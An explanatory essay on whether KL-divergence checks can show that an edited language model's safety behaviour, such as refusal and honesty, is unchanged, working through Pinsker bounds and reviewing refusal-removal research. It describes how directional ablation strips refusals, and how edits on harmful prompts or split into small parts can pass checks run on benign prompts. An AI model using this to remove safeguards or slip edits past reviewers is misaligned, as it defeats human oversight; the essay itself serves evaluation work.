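# Can an edit change a language model's safety behaviour and still pass a divergence check?

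## What a divergence check is and what it is taken to show

A divergence check compares a language model with an edited version of it. The tester gives both the same prompts, measures how much their output probabilities differ, and passes the edit if the difference is small. Developers run such checks after compressing a model, retraining it or altering its weights directly. Many of them treat a small difference as evidence that the edited model still behaves like the original. Anyone who has to approve an edited model for use needs to know whether that inference holds for safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests and telling the truth.

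*What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an edit to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that was meant to remove its tendency to refuse. On ordinary prompts, the edited model differed from the original by 0.034 on the usual measure, KL divergence, where zero means identical. By the customary standard, such an edit counts as clean. The post is a weak source on its own, since it had no peer review and LessWrong's automated screening rejected it under a rule against text written with the help of language models. But the situation it describes is ordinary. Suppose an organisation wants to deploy this model and a reviewer has to decide whether to release it. The reviewer knows that the refusals were removed on purpose but needs to find out whether anything else in the model's behaviour has changed, and the main evidence available is the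 figure of 0.034.

Regulated industries face a similar decision. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act exempts some changes from re-assessment if the provider determined them in advance, and that the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices specify modifications in advance. Both arrangements assume there is evidence that an update changed behaviour only where the developer declared it would.

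### From a prompt to next-token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in the transformer, the design behind most chat models. The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of layers then adds to these vectors, bringing in information from earlier tokens. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one by exponentiating each score and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores.

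That set is the model's prediction of the next token. To produce a response, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A response of 300 tokens therefore involves 300 distributions, each depending on the tokens already chosen.

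An edit is any change to a trained model. A developer may change the weights (the numbers learned in training) directly, for instance to correct a stored fact. Directional ablation, the technique in the Qwen case, removes one direction from the model's internal activations, or from the weights that write to them. Fine-tuning continues training on new examples, people's preferences between responses, or rewards. Compression saves memory and computing time by storing the weights at lower precision (quantisation) or removing some of them. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and add a vector to the activations while the model runs. A compressed model should behave exactly as before, while a fine-tuned model should behave differently only where its developer intended.

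### Measuring the difference

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Let P be the original model's distribution over the next token and Q the edited model's. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. In words, it is the expected log-ratio of the original model's probabilities to the edited model's. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to compute a value by hand:

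| Next token | Original model | Edited model | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.60) = 0.108 |
| "I" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.30) = −0.081 |
| "The" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.10) = 0 |

The total is 0.027 nats. Individual terms can be negative, but the sum never is, and it equals zero only if the two distributions are identical. The order of the models also matters. Swapping P and Q in the same example gives 0.029 nats. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) puts the original model first in its main measure of preserved behaviour and reverses the order in one of its diagnostics, so two published values may not be comparable even if both are called KL.

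To turn the measure into a check, the tester computes it for each prompt in a chosen set and compares the results with a tolerance. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* distinguishes two rules for this comparison. One requires the average over the prompts to stay within the tolerance, and the other requires the value for every prompt to stay within it.

Total variation is easier to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and it lies between 0 and 1. In the table it is 0.10, because the probability that the response begins with "I" rises from 0.20 to 0.30. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, though some papers, including *NeuronGuard* (2026), use the full sum, which is twice as large. A small KL divergence limits how large total variation can be, by Pinsker's inequality.

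Perplexity measures how well a single model predicts a text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, and so does a model that gave both tokens 1/4. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) cites this kind of cancellation as a reason to report KL divergence alongside perplexity when judging compressed models.

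Testers also have to choose where in the text to measure. First-token KL divergence covers only the prediction for the first token of the response, which the model makes at the last token of the query. It takes little compute because it requires no text generation, and Arditi and colleagues use this version. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) proposes measuring at the same position as a baseline for judging how much a factual edit has changed a model.

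To measure teacher-forced divergence, the tester has both models read the same fixed response, instead of writing their own, and averages the divergence over all its tokens. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), which compares refusal-removal methods, uses the original model's responses to harmless prompts and averages the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give each token. This measure uses only the tokens that appear, so it can be negative for a particular response. Dutta and colleagues compare the full distributions at every token of fixed answer options, which cannot give a negative value. *KLOD* (2026), a method for factual edits, reports divergence over the prompt and over the answer separately.

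For scale, llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, a documentation page for a popular program that runs compressed models, lists results for Llama 3 8B on encyclopedia text. A common 8-bit version had a mean KL divergence of 0.0014 and agreed with the 16-bit model on the most probable token 97.7% of the time. A common 4-bit version had a mean of 0.031 and agreed 91.9% of the time. The Qwen figure of 0.034 is close to the 4-bit result, but it comes from a different model and different text, so the similarity may mean little. The personal blog post *Measuring model quantisation quality with KL divergence* (2026) gives rough bands for interpreting these numbers, such as essentially identical below 0.0001 and substantially different above 0.1. The post recommends the bands only as an aid to ranking and leaves open whether users would notice the drift typical of 4-bit models.

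### What the check is for

Developers use divergence checks mainly to show that a model kept its general ability after an edit. The clearest example is compression, where Dutta and colleagues describe the goal as a drop-in replacement for the original model. They therefore separate capability metrics, such as accuracy and perplexity, which measure how good a model is, from distance metrics, such as KL divergence, which measure how closely it imitates another model. Benchmark accuracy can stay level while many individual answers change, and a developer who promised a replacement should care about those changes. llama.cpp uses both perplexity and KL divergence to judge how much quality a model loses in compression.

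Research on refusal uses the check as a filter. Arditi and colleagues had many candidate directions whose removal might stop a model from refusing, but removing some of them would also have disrupted its other behaviour. They therefore measured first-token KL divergence on harmless instructions and discarded candidates whose removal significantly changed the model's behaviour on those instructions. Young also accepts only edits that keep first-token KL divergence under a fixed limit.

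The same quantity is often used as a penalty in training. The developer adds a term to the training objective that grows as the new model's probabilities drift from the original's, which discourages changes that the task does not require. Usama and Qadir list such penalties, applied on generic text or during reinforcement learning, among the usual remedies for unintended change. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a safety training method, has a related aim but pursues it through the choice of training data. For benign prompts, it trains on the original model's own responses after a safety filter, and the paper proves that these have the smallest KL divergence from the original of all targets the filter accepts.

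People draw stronger or weaker conclusions from a low value. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), another safety-training paper, found high KL divergence on safety prompts and low KL divergence on general ones, and concluded from the second finding that the training had preserved the model's general reasoning. That is a claim about ability, and the paper measured the safety prompts separately. A reviewer who has only the value for ordinary prompts and treats it as proof that the model is intact is making a much broader claim, which covers the model's dispositions as well as its abilities.

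### Dispositions, capabilities and honesty

A disposition is what a model tends to do in a given kind of situation. Many researchers call this a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies to behave in particular ways, such as stereotyping or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, distinguishes capabilities, the tasks a model can complete, from propensities, the behaviours it may show while completing them.

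Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group. It could find the best allocation, but its bias leads it to a worse one. Similarly, a model that refuses to write malicious code may be able to write it, so an edit can remove the refusal without teaching the model anything new. Unlike more capability, more of a disposition is not always better. A model that refuses harmless requests is faulty, as is one that refuses nothing, so a check on dispositions should detect changes in either direction.

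A disposition also differs from average output. Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful, and that an edit turns every refusal of such a request into compliance while leaving all other responses alone. The model then gives the same response to 999 of every thousand requests, but it has lost its disposition to refuse harmful ones. To detect the change, a tester has to use prompts that would reveal the disposition and count flips, meaning prompts on which the edited model's decision differs from the original's. (Dutta and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.) Counting flips in free text requires a judge, which is a model or rule that labels each response, for example as refusal or compliance. Arditi and colleagues use both a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and a separate model trained to recognise harmful content.

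A model is accurate if what it takes to be true is true, and honest if what it states matches what it takes to be true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test the two separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first give a model a reason to misstate a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and record its statement. They then remove that pressure, ask neutral questions about the same fact, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They count a statement that contradicts the belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts as an inaccuracy. "Belief" here means only a stable answer in the absence of pressure, so the test does not require a view on whether models believe things as people do.

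Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). They also argue that well-known truthfulness benchmarks mostly measure accuracy. A lower score on such a benchmark after an edit could therefore mean that the model has lost knowledge, or that it still has the knowledge but states it less often.

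### From a pass to unchanged dispositions

The inference from "the edit passed" to "the model's dispositions are unchanged" depends on five premises. If any of them is false, the dispositions may still be unchanged, but the pass is no longer good evidence that they are.

1. The tested prompts represent the situations that matter. Most checks use benign prompts or encyclopedia text. The inference assumes that agreement there carries over to harmful requests, to questions with a popular but false answer, and to situations that reward a lie.

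2. The average hides no large local change. A mean of 0.034 over a hundred prompts can arise from a hundred values of 0.034. It can also arise from 99 values of zero and a single value of 3.4. A rule that every prompt must stay within the tolerance removes this ambiguity for the prompts tested, though not for any others.

3. A small change in probability means a small change in conduct. Probabilities move by degrees, whereas a model either gives the dangerous instructions or withholds them. The inference assumes that few of the decisions that matter lie so close to the tipping point that a slight shift would reverse them.

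4. The part measured stands for the whole response. A first-token measurement covers one distribution out of perhaps several hundred. Teacher-forced divergence covers them all, but along a text that the edited model might not have written.

5. The edit was not itself selected to score well on the check. A developer may measure divergence once, after finishing an edit. Arditi and colleagues and Young instead used it to choose among candidate edits, so a low value for the chosen edit is partly a product of the search. The inference assumes that the value is low because the model changed little overall, and that the search did not simply favour changes to which the measure is insensitive.

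## What a small divergence guarantees

A small KL divergence limits how much the probability of any behaviour can have changed on the prompts and tokens that the tester measured. The limit comes from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory that connects KL divergence to total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

Total variation is the largest difference in probability over all events, so the limit holds for every event, including those the tester never thought to look for. The Qwen model's divergence is 0.034 nats. Half of that is 0.017, and the square root of 0.017 is 0.13, so no event's probability can have changed by more than 13 percentage points. At a divergence of 0.1 nats, the limit is 22 points.

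### Why the inequality holds

The proof first replaces the vocabulary with a yes/no question, such as whether the next token belongs to some set A. Let p be the probability of "yes" under the original model and q the probability under the edited one. Merging many tokens into two outcomes discards information, which cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The divergence between the two yes/no distributions, written kl(p, q), is therefore at most the full KL divergence. This is the data-processing inequality, which *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) uses to reduce problems about arbitrary distributions to problems about yes/no events. In the three-token example above, the full divergence was 0.0268 nats. If the question is whether the response begins with "I", then p = 0.20, q = 0.30 and the yes/no divergence is 0.0257 nats.

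It remains to show that kl(p, q) is at least 2(p − q)². Hold p fixed and let q vary. Both quantities are zero at q = p, and the slope of their difference is

$$\frac{d}{dq}\Big[\mathrm{kl}(p,q)-2(p-q)^2\Big]=(q-p)\left(\frac{1}{q(1-q)}-4\right)$$

Since q(1 − q) never exceeds 1/4, the second bracket is never negative. The difference therefore falls to zero as q approaches p from below and rises as q increases past p, so it is never negative. If we choose A to be the event whose probability differs most between the two models, then p − q is the total variation, and Pinsker's inequality follows.

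The argument also works for averages. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the mean KL divergence over a set of prompts limits how much the average rate of a behaviour can change over those prompts. The behaviour can be defined differently for each prompt, so "gives the correct answer" qualifies even though the correct answer varies. Their result also covers quantities that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as a judge's score for each response.

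These limits give the largest change an edit could make, and the actual change may be smaller. The divergence may come entirely from choices between equivalent words. An edit that makes the model say "Certainly" more often and "Sure" less often has a positive KL divergence but may leave the refusal rate unchanged. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that using kl(p, q) directly always gives a limit at least as tight as Pinsker's inequality, though this limit has no closed formula and the tester has to solve for it numerically. At 0.034 nats, it lets an event of probability 50% rise to 63%, almost the full 13 points that Pinsker's inequality allows, but an event of probability 98% can fall only to 92%.

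### Untested prompts and uneven averages

Pinsker's inequality applies to one prompt at a time, because each prompt has its own pair of distributions. Suppose that an edit makes the model comply with any request if the prompt contains a certain phrase, and changes nothing otherwise. The divergence is exactly zero on prompts without the phrase, so testing a million of them would not reveal the change. Few real edits are so selective, because a network uses the same weights for every prompt and a change in one place often has effects elsewhere. How often this happens has to be measured, since it can't be derived from the inequality. Drawing test prompts at random from the requests that users will send helps estimate the average divergence over those requests, but it doesn't help with harmful requests if the tester draws only from benign ones.

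The mean can also stay small when behaviour changes greatly on a prompt that the tester did include. If an edit adds 3 nats of divergence on one prompt in 1,000 and nothing on the others, the mean rises by 0.003, less than a tenth of the Qwen figure. Lowering the probability of a refusal from 96% to 4% can add as little as 2.9 nats, so a mean of 0.034 over 1,000 prompts is compatible with 11 such reversals.

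Pinsker's inequality holds in this example, since 11 reversals in 1,000 prompts move the average refusal rate by about one percentage point. But a reviewer wants to know about the harmful requests among those prompts. To limit the mean divergence for a subgroup, the tester has to divide the overall mean by the subgroup's share of the test set. If 1% of the prompts are harmful, an overall mean of 0.034 nats shows only that the mean on the harmful ones is at most 3.4 nats. Pinsker's limit on the change in refusal rate reaches 100 percentage points at 2 nats, so it doesn't rule out any change in refusals on the harmful prompts.

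### From one token to a whole response

KL divergence adds up along a response. By the chain rule, the divergence between two models' distributions over complete responses of T tokens is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{1:T}\,\|\,Q_{1:T})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here y<sub><t</sub> is the text before position t. The tester samples text from the original model, computes the next-token divergence at every position and adds the results. An average of 0.03 nats per token therefore adds up to 6 nats over 200 tokens.

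At such values Pinsker's inequality has nothing to offer. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) sets it beside an alternative that never exceeds 1, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\;\le\;\sqrt{1-e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}}$$

According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), this bound becomes the tighter of the two when the divergence exceeds about 1.6 nats. The table applies both bounds to a divergence of 0.03 nats per token.

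| Response length | Total divergence | Pinsker ceiling | Bretagnolle–Huber ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.03 nats | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 10 tokens | 0.3 nats | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 50 tokens | 1.5 nats | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 100 tokens | 3 nats | none | 0.97 |
| 200 tokens | 6 nats | none | 0.999 |

A ceiling of 0.999 allows nearly any change in behaviour, but it is not evidence that behaviour changed, because most of the 6 nats may reflect differences in wording. Even the 8-bit model in llama.cpp's results, which has a mean divergence of 0.0014 nats per token on encyclopedia text, would accumulate 0.28 nats over 200 tokens. At that divergence, Pinsker's inequality allows the probability of a behaviour to shift by up to 37 percentage points.

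Averaging the divergence per token makes a change concentrated in a few tokens especially hard to see. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 96% of the time, and an edit lowers this to 4% by changing the model's predictions for the first token. The tester runs both models on the original refusal. The divergence at the first token is at least 2.9 nats. But once the text begins "I'm sorry, but", both models may give the same predictions for the rest, in which case the later tokens add nothing. Over a refusal of 200 tokens, the average can then be as low as 0.015 nats, less than half the Qwen figure.

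Measuring only the first token avoids this dilution but covers less of the response. A small first-token KL divergence limits the change in anything the first token determines, such as whether the response begins with "I". The data-processing inequality extends this limit to the rest of the response only if both models continue in the same way after the same first token. An edited model may begin with "I" and then comply, and first-token KL divergence does not limit how often it does.

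### Answers that are nearly tied

The discussion so far has assumed sampling. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a slight shift in probabilities can change its choice. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.55 and another 0.45, and an edit swaps the two values. The divergence is 0.020 nats. Under sampling, the first answer becomes 10 percentage points less likely, which is just within the limit set by Pinsker's inequality. Under greedy decoding, the first answer goes from being given every time to never being given. A divergence of 0.005 nats is enough to make the two answers equally likely.

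Many applications sample at a low temperature, meaning they divide all scores by a number below one before computing the probabilities. This widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 0.25, probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 become 0.69 and 0.31, so the same edit shifts the first answer's probability by 38 percentage points. A divergence computed at the ordinary temperature of 1 places no such limit on sampling at 0.25.

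In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) also proves a limit for greedy decoding. The most probable token at a position can change only if the total variation there is at least half that token's lead over the runner-up. For another token to overtake it, the leader's loss in probability and the other token's gain must together cover the lead, and neither can exceed the total variation. If the divergence at a position is 0.034 nats, the total variation is at most 0.13, so a token that leads by more than 26 percentage points stays the most probable.

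Experiments on compression are consistent with this. Dutta and colleagues found that answers to multiple-choice questions were most likely to change when the best answer had a small lead over the second-best. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, the lead averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Low-precision arithmetic also rounds some scores into exact ties, which Felicio found at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps.

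Safety behaviour is therefore most vulnerable where competing responses have similar probabilities. A model that refuses a plainly dangerous request by a wide margin has some protection at the token where it refuses. It has much less protection on a borderline request, or on a question where a true answer and a popular false one are about equally probable.

### Rare acts and the order of the models

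Some behaviours matter even if they almost never happen. Suppose the original model inserts a security flaw into its code in one response out of 10,000, and the edited model does so in one out of 100. Over a million responses, the expected count rises from 100 to 10,000. The divergence over whole responses, with the original model as the first argument, can still be as low as 0.0095 nats. The probability rose by less than one percentage point, which is well within the limit set by Pinsker's inequality. But the inequality limits the difference between the two probabilities, and a reviewer of rare and serious acts cares about their ratio.

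Putting the edited model first raises the minimum divergence for the same change to 0.036 nats, nearly four times the minimum with the original model first. KL divergence weights each log-ratio by the probability under the model that comes first. The flaw became 100 times more likely, so its log-ratio is large, but its weight is only 1 in 10,000 under the original model, compared with 1 in 100 under the edited model.

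Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a sharper form of Pinsker's inequality that reflects this. If p is the event's probability under the model that comes first and q its probability under the other, then

$$p\;\le\;q+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{kl}(p,q)}{\max\{\ln(1/q),\,2\}}}$$

Consider an event to which the original model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a divergence of 0.034. With the edited model first, the probability can rise by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 13 under the ordinary inequality. Solving the exact equation lowers the limit to a probability of just under 1%. With the original model first, the exact limit is about 3.4%. Checks that put the original first are therefore less sensitive to new rare acts, which are often what a safety reviewer fears most. They are more sensitive to the loss of a rare behaviour, such as a warning that the original model adds to one response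 in 100.

### How many decisions a given divergence changes

Felicio measured how many decisions an edit changes in practice, using 802 altered copies of 19 open models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Nine methods were used to make the copies, including storing weights at lower precision, removing weights or whole layers, and adding random noise. The original model and the altered copy read the same text, usually the original's own greedy response. At each position, Felicio recorded the KL divergence, the total variation and whether the most probable token had changed, which counts as a flip. The texts included maths problems, exam questions and encyclopedia passages, and the study covered 54 pairs of a model and a set of texts. A single response contains many positions where a flip can occur, and many flips affect only the wording, so the rates below give little direct information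 about how often a model refuses.

Within each pair, the share of changed tokens grew roughly as the square root of KL divergence. Suppose an edit shifts each token's score by an amount proportional to a small number ε. The gap between the two leading tokens then also shifts in proportion to ε. Tokens change wherever the original gap was smaller than this shift, and if small gaps are spread fairly evenly, the number of such positions is proportional to ε too. KL divergence grows as ε² because it is a smooth function with its minimum, zero, where nothing has changed. The share of changed tokens is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence.

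The fitted exponents averaged between 0.48 and 0.53 across the five sets of texts, close to the predicted 0.5. The relation held for divergences up to about 0.25 nats. Above that, the number of changed tokens grew faster than the square root of the divergence, and at 2-bit precision nearly every decision changed. Improvements in KL divergence overstate improvements in behaviour, because cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the number of changed tokens. Felicio saw this in Gemma models that their developer had trained for 4-bit storage. These had 29–57% of the KL divergence of models given ordinary 4-bit compression, but 55–77% of the changed tokens.

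The share of changed tokens was close to the mean total variation itself, with no square root needed. The share divided by the mean total variation had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. At a mean total variation of 0.05, about 5% of the tokens had changed. Felicio's proven limit allows far more changes, and the copies typically reached only 16% of it. The ratio therefore depends on how compression disturbs a model's scores, and Felicio found that this disturbance resembles random noise.

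KL divergence had no comparable fixed rate. The share of changed tokens per unit of its square root ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across models and texts. At 0.034 nats, that means between 2.4% and 10.4% of tokens change. The main cause is that testers average KL divergence over tokens before taking the square root. For example, two texts of 100 tokens can both have a mean of 0.01 nats. If every token in the first text contributes 0.01 nats, the average of the square roots is 0.1. If a single token in the second contributes 1 nat and the rest contribute nothing, the average is 0.01. Many more positions are at risk in the first text, even though the reported divergence is the same. Maths problems are more like the second text because most of their tokens are almost certain, while encyclopedia text spreads its uncertainty more evenly.

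KL divergence therefore ranks copies well within one test but less well between tests. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. For the same model and texts, KL divergence was lower for the copy with more changed tokens in 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and texts, this error rate was 10.8%, against 1.3% for total variation. Dutta and colleagues had likewise found a rank correlation of 0.98 between KL divergence and changed answers on MMLU, but this doesn't show whether the same KL divergence corresponds to the same rate of changed answers on another benchmark.

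Felicio also registered predictions in advance for Python code, which the main study did not include. The ratio to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models, and the square-root pattern held. Three predictions about KL divergence each failed for at least half of the models. One of them, that every compression method would stay close to a shared curve, failed for all eight. Another registered test used three new models and real compression software. The ratio stayed in the expected range for 37 of the 38 copies made with that software or released by the developer. But across all copies, the median ratio on code was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.99 for Granite, both below the range Felicio had registered.

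These results may not apply to edits that aim to change a disposition. Felicio did not test fine-tuning in general or directional ablation, and warns that fine-tuned models need their own check. Felicio also found that compression narrowed the leading token's advantage about as often as it widened it, whereas an edit designed to remove refusals shifts the model mainly in one direction. By Felicio's formula, shifts of the same average size would change twice as many tokens if they all narrowed that advantage.

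The number of changed tokens also doesn't measure how much the changes harm performance. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both versions had a divergence of 0.10 nats on maths problems and nearly the same share of changed tokens, but one lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. When effects on a capability differ this much at the same divergence, there is little reason to expect divergence to determine the effect on refusal or honesty.

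### When a divergence would bound a disposition

For KL divergence to limit a change in disposition, the tester would have to measure it on prompts that reveal the disposition. For refusal, these are harmful requests worded as users would word them. The tester would also have to sample whole responses from the original model, at the application's temperature, and add up the divergence over each response instead of averaging it per token. Each prompt would have to meet the tolerance separately, so that the check limits the worst case as well as the mean.

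Rare acts call for a worst-case limit over outcomes too. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, describe a family of divergences that includes a suitable measure, the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities for any outcome:

$$D_{\infty}(Q\,\|\,P)=\ln\max_i\frac{Q(i)}{P(i)}$$

If P is again the original model and Q the edited one, a value of 0.1 nats means that no event is more than 1.11 times as likely under Q as under P. If an event's probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, this measure is at least 4.6 nats, so the tester could not miss the change.

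Such a strict measure is hard to use. A harmless word whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million gives 6.9 nats, so most real edits would fail. The measure is also much harder to compute for long responses. The chain rule for KL divergence takes an average over the preceding text that a tester can estimate from samples. *Shifted Composition III* (2024) explains that the corresponding rule for the wider family uses a supremum instead. The tester would have to find the preceding text on which the models differ most, which sampling may never produce.

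Even the ordinary KL limit is strict when it covers whole responses. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that a refusal rate has moved by no more than one percentage point only if the total divergence is below 0.0002 nats, which is one millionth of a nat per token over 200 tokens. For a model that refuses 99% of the time, the exact calculation gives a looser limit. A total below 0.0031 nats, or about 0.000016 per token, rules out a fall below 98%. llama.cpp's 8-bit model, which most users would regard as a faithful copy, has about 90 times that per-token divergence on encyclopedia text. Few useful edits could meet these limits, so a reviewer who needs to know the refusal rate has to have someone run the edited model on harmful requests and count the refusals.

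## Refusal under a divergence limit

Arditi and colleagues introduced the edit used in the Qwen case, and they also limited divergence when choosing what to remove. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in the activations that controlled whether it refused.

To find the direction, they recorded a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting vector points from typical harmless activations towards typical harmful ones. Directional ablation removes every activation's component along this vector and leaves the rest unchanged.

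They then tested the direction by removing it and by adding it. Before the edit, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and often produced unsafe content. Adding the vector on 100 harmless instructions made the models refuse more often. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, one Gemma model replied that the information could be dangerous. The direction was therefore necessary for refusal and enough to cause it.

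The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, also affected how much refusal disappeared. On a benchmark of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% without a system prompt and 22.6% with its default one, which includes safety guidelines. The edited Qwen 7B complied with at least 74% either way. A reviewer can't tell from a single divergence value which of these rates to expect from the edited Llama model.

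### What the filter measured

To protect the models' other behaviour, Arditi and colleagues discarded any candidate direction whose removal produced a mean first-token KL divergence of 0.1 nats or more over 32 harmless instructions. Of the candidates that also met their other conditions, they chose the one whose removal suppressed refusal most.

The chosen directions had divergences between 0.014 and 0.092 nats. Qwen 72B's divergence was 0.034 nats, the same as that of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that the reviewer has to assess. Qwen 72B complied with 8.5% of the benchmark's harmful requests before the edit and 78.0% after it.

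An average over harmless instructions can't detect a change confined to harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues narrowed the check further by first dropping any harmless instructions that the model would probably refuse. This makes sense when estimating a direction, but it also removes the borderline requests on which a loss of refusal would have raised the measured divergence.

Ablation is likely to cause little divergence on harmless prompts because it only removes each activation's component along the refusal direction. In Qwen 1.8B, activations aligned strongly with that direction on harmful instructions and much less on harmless ones. The edit therefore disturbs the model most on harmful prompts, which the filter leaves out.

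Other figures that Arditi and colleagues report imply a minimum divergence on harmful prompts. They estimated the probability p that a response opens with one of the model's usual refusal tokens, and converted it to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). They kept only harmful instructions for which p was at least one half before the edit. After the edit, the mean log-odds for Qwen 72B were −4.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.4%. By the data-processing inequality, the mean first-token KL divergence on these harmful instructions was at least

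$$\mathrm{kl}(0.5,\,0.014)=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.014}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.986}\approx 1.4\ \text{nats}$$

This minimum of 1.4 nats is about 40 times the divergence on harmless instructions. Variation between prompts can only raise it, because the divergence is a convex function of the log-odds. Of the 13 edited models, Qwen 72B was still the most likely to open with a refusal, so the minimum applies to the other 12 as well. If Arditi and colleagues had applied their limit of 0.1 to harmful prompts, all 13 edits would have failed.

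The edit also weakens refusal in languages other than the one used to find the direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, used a similar filter with a divergence limit of 0.2. They estimated directions from English prompts and tested the edited models on 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. Compliance rose in every language in which the models had refused reliably. It also rose in Yoruba, where refusal was already weak. Gemma 2 9B complied with 57% of the Yoruba prompts before the edit and 87% after it.

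### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues presented their result as proof that such a direction exists, and left open what it represents. It might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found a more complicated structure in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks the model can't do or requests too vague to answer. Each kind had its own direction, but adding or subtracting any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. They attribute this to a core that all the kinds share, with additional features that affect the style of a refusal.

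*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two other findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model may still represent a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing. Finding several directions doesn't show that an editor has to remove more than one, however, and Young cites other work in which a single dimension was enough to steer safety refusals.

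In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) tested the single-direction edit on GLM-5.3-Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model. Across seven sets of harmful requests, removing one direction lowered the refusal rate by 41 to 89 percentage points. They detected no change in capability. Removing a random direction at right angles to the first left refusal unchanged, so the effect depended on which direction they removed.

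The model still refused some requests about violence, sexual content and hate after every edit Shi and colleagues made, even when they removed up to 12 dimensions fitted to such requests. The refusal rate fell least on the sets with the most requests of this kind. The overall refusal rate of a model edited this way therefore depends on the mix of topics in the test, so two testers could report quite different rates for the same weights.

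Shi and colleagues also split the edit into three parts, each covering one group of weights. Applied separately, the parts removed 1.6%, 3.9% and 14.8% of refusals. Together they removed 77.6%, nearly four times the sum. Three updates could therefore each look minor when a tester compares them separately with the original, but remove most refusals when combined.

### One limit and almost every refusal rate

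Young provides the most direct evidence on what a fixed divergence limit means for refusal. Young examined whether newer models resist refusal removal better than older ones, using five pairs of earlier and later releases with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Each model was edited with four or five methods. Most remove one or more refusal directions, but one adjusts weights, without estimating a direction, until the model's internal outputs on harmful prompts resemble those on harmless ones.

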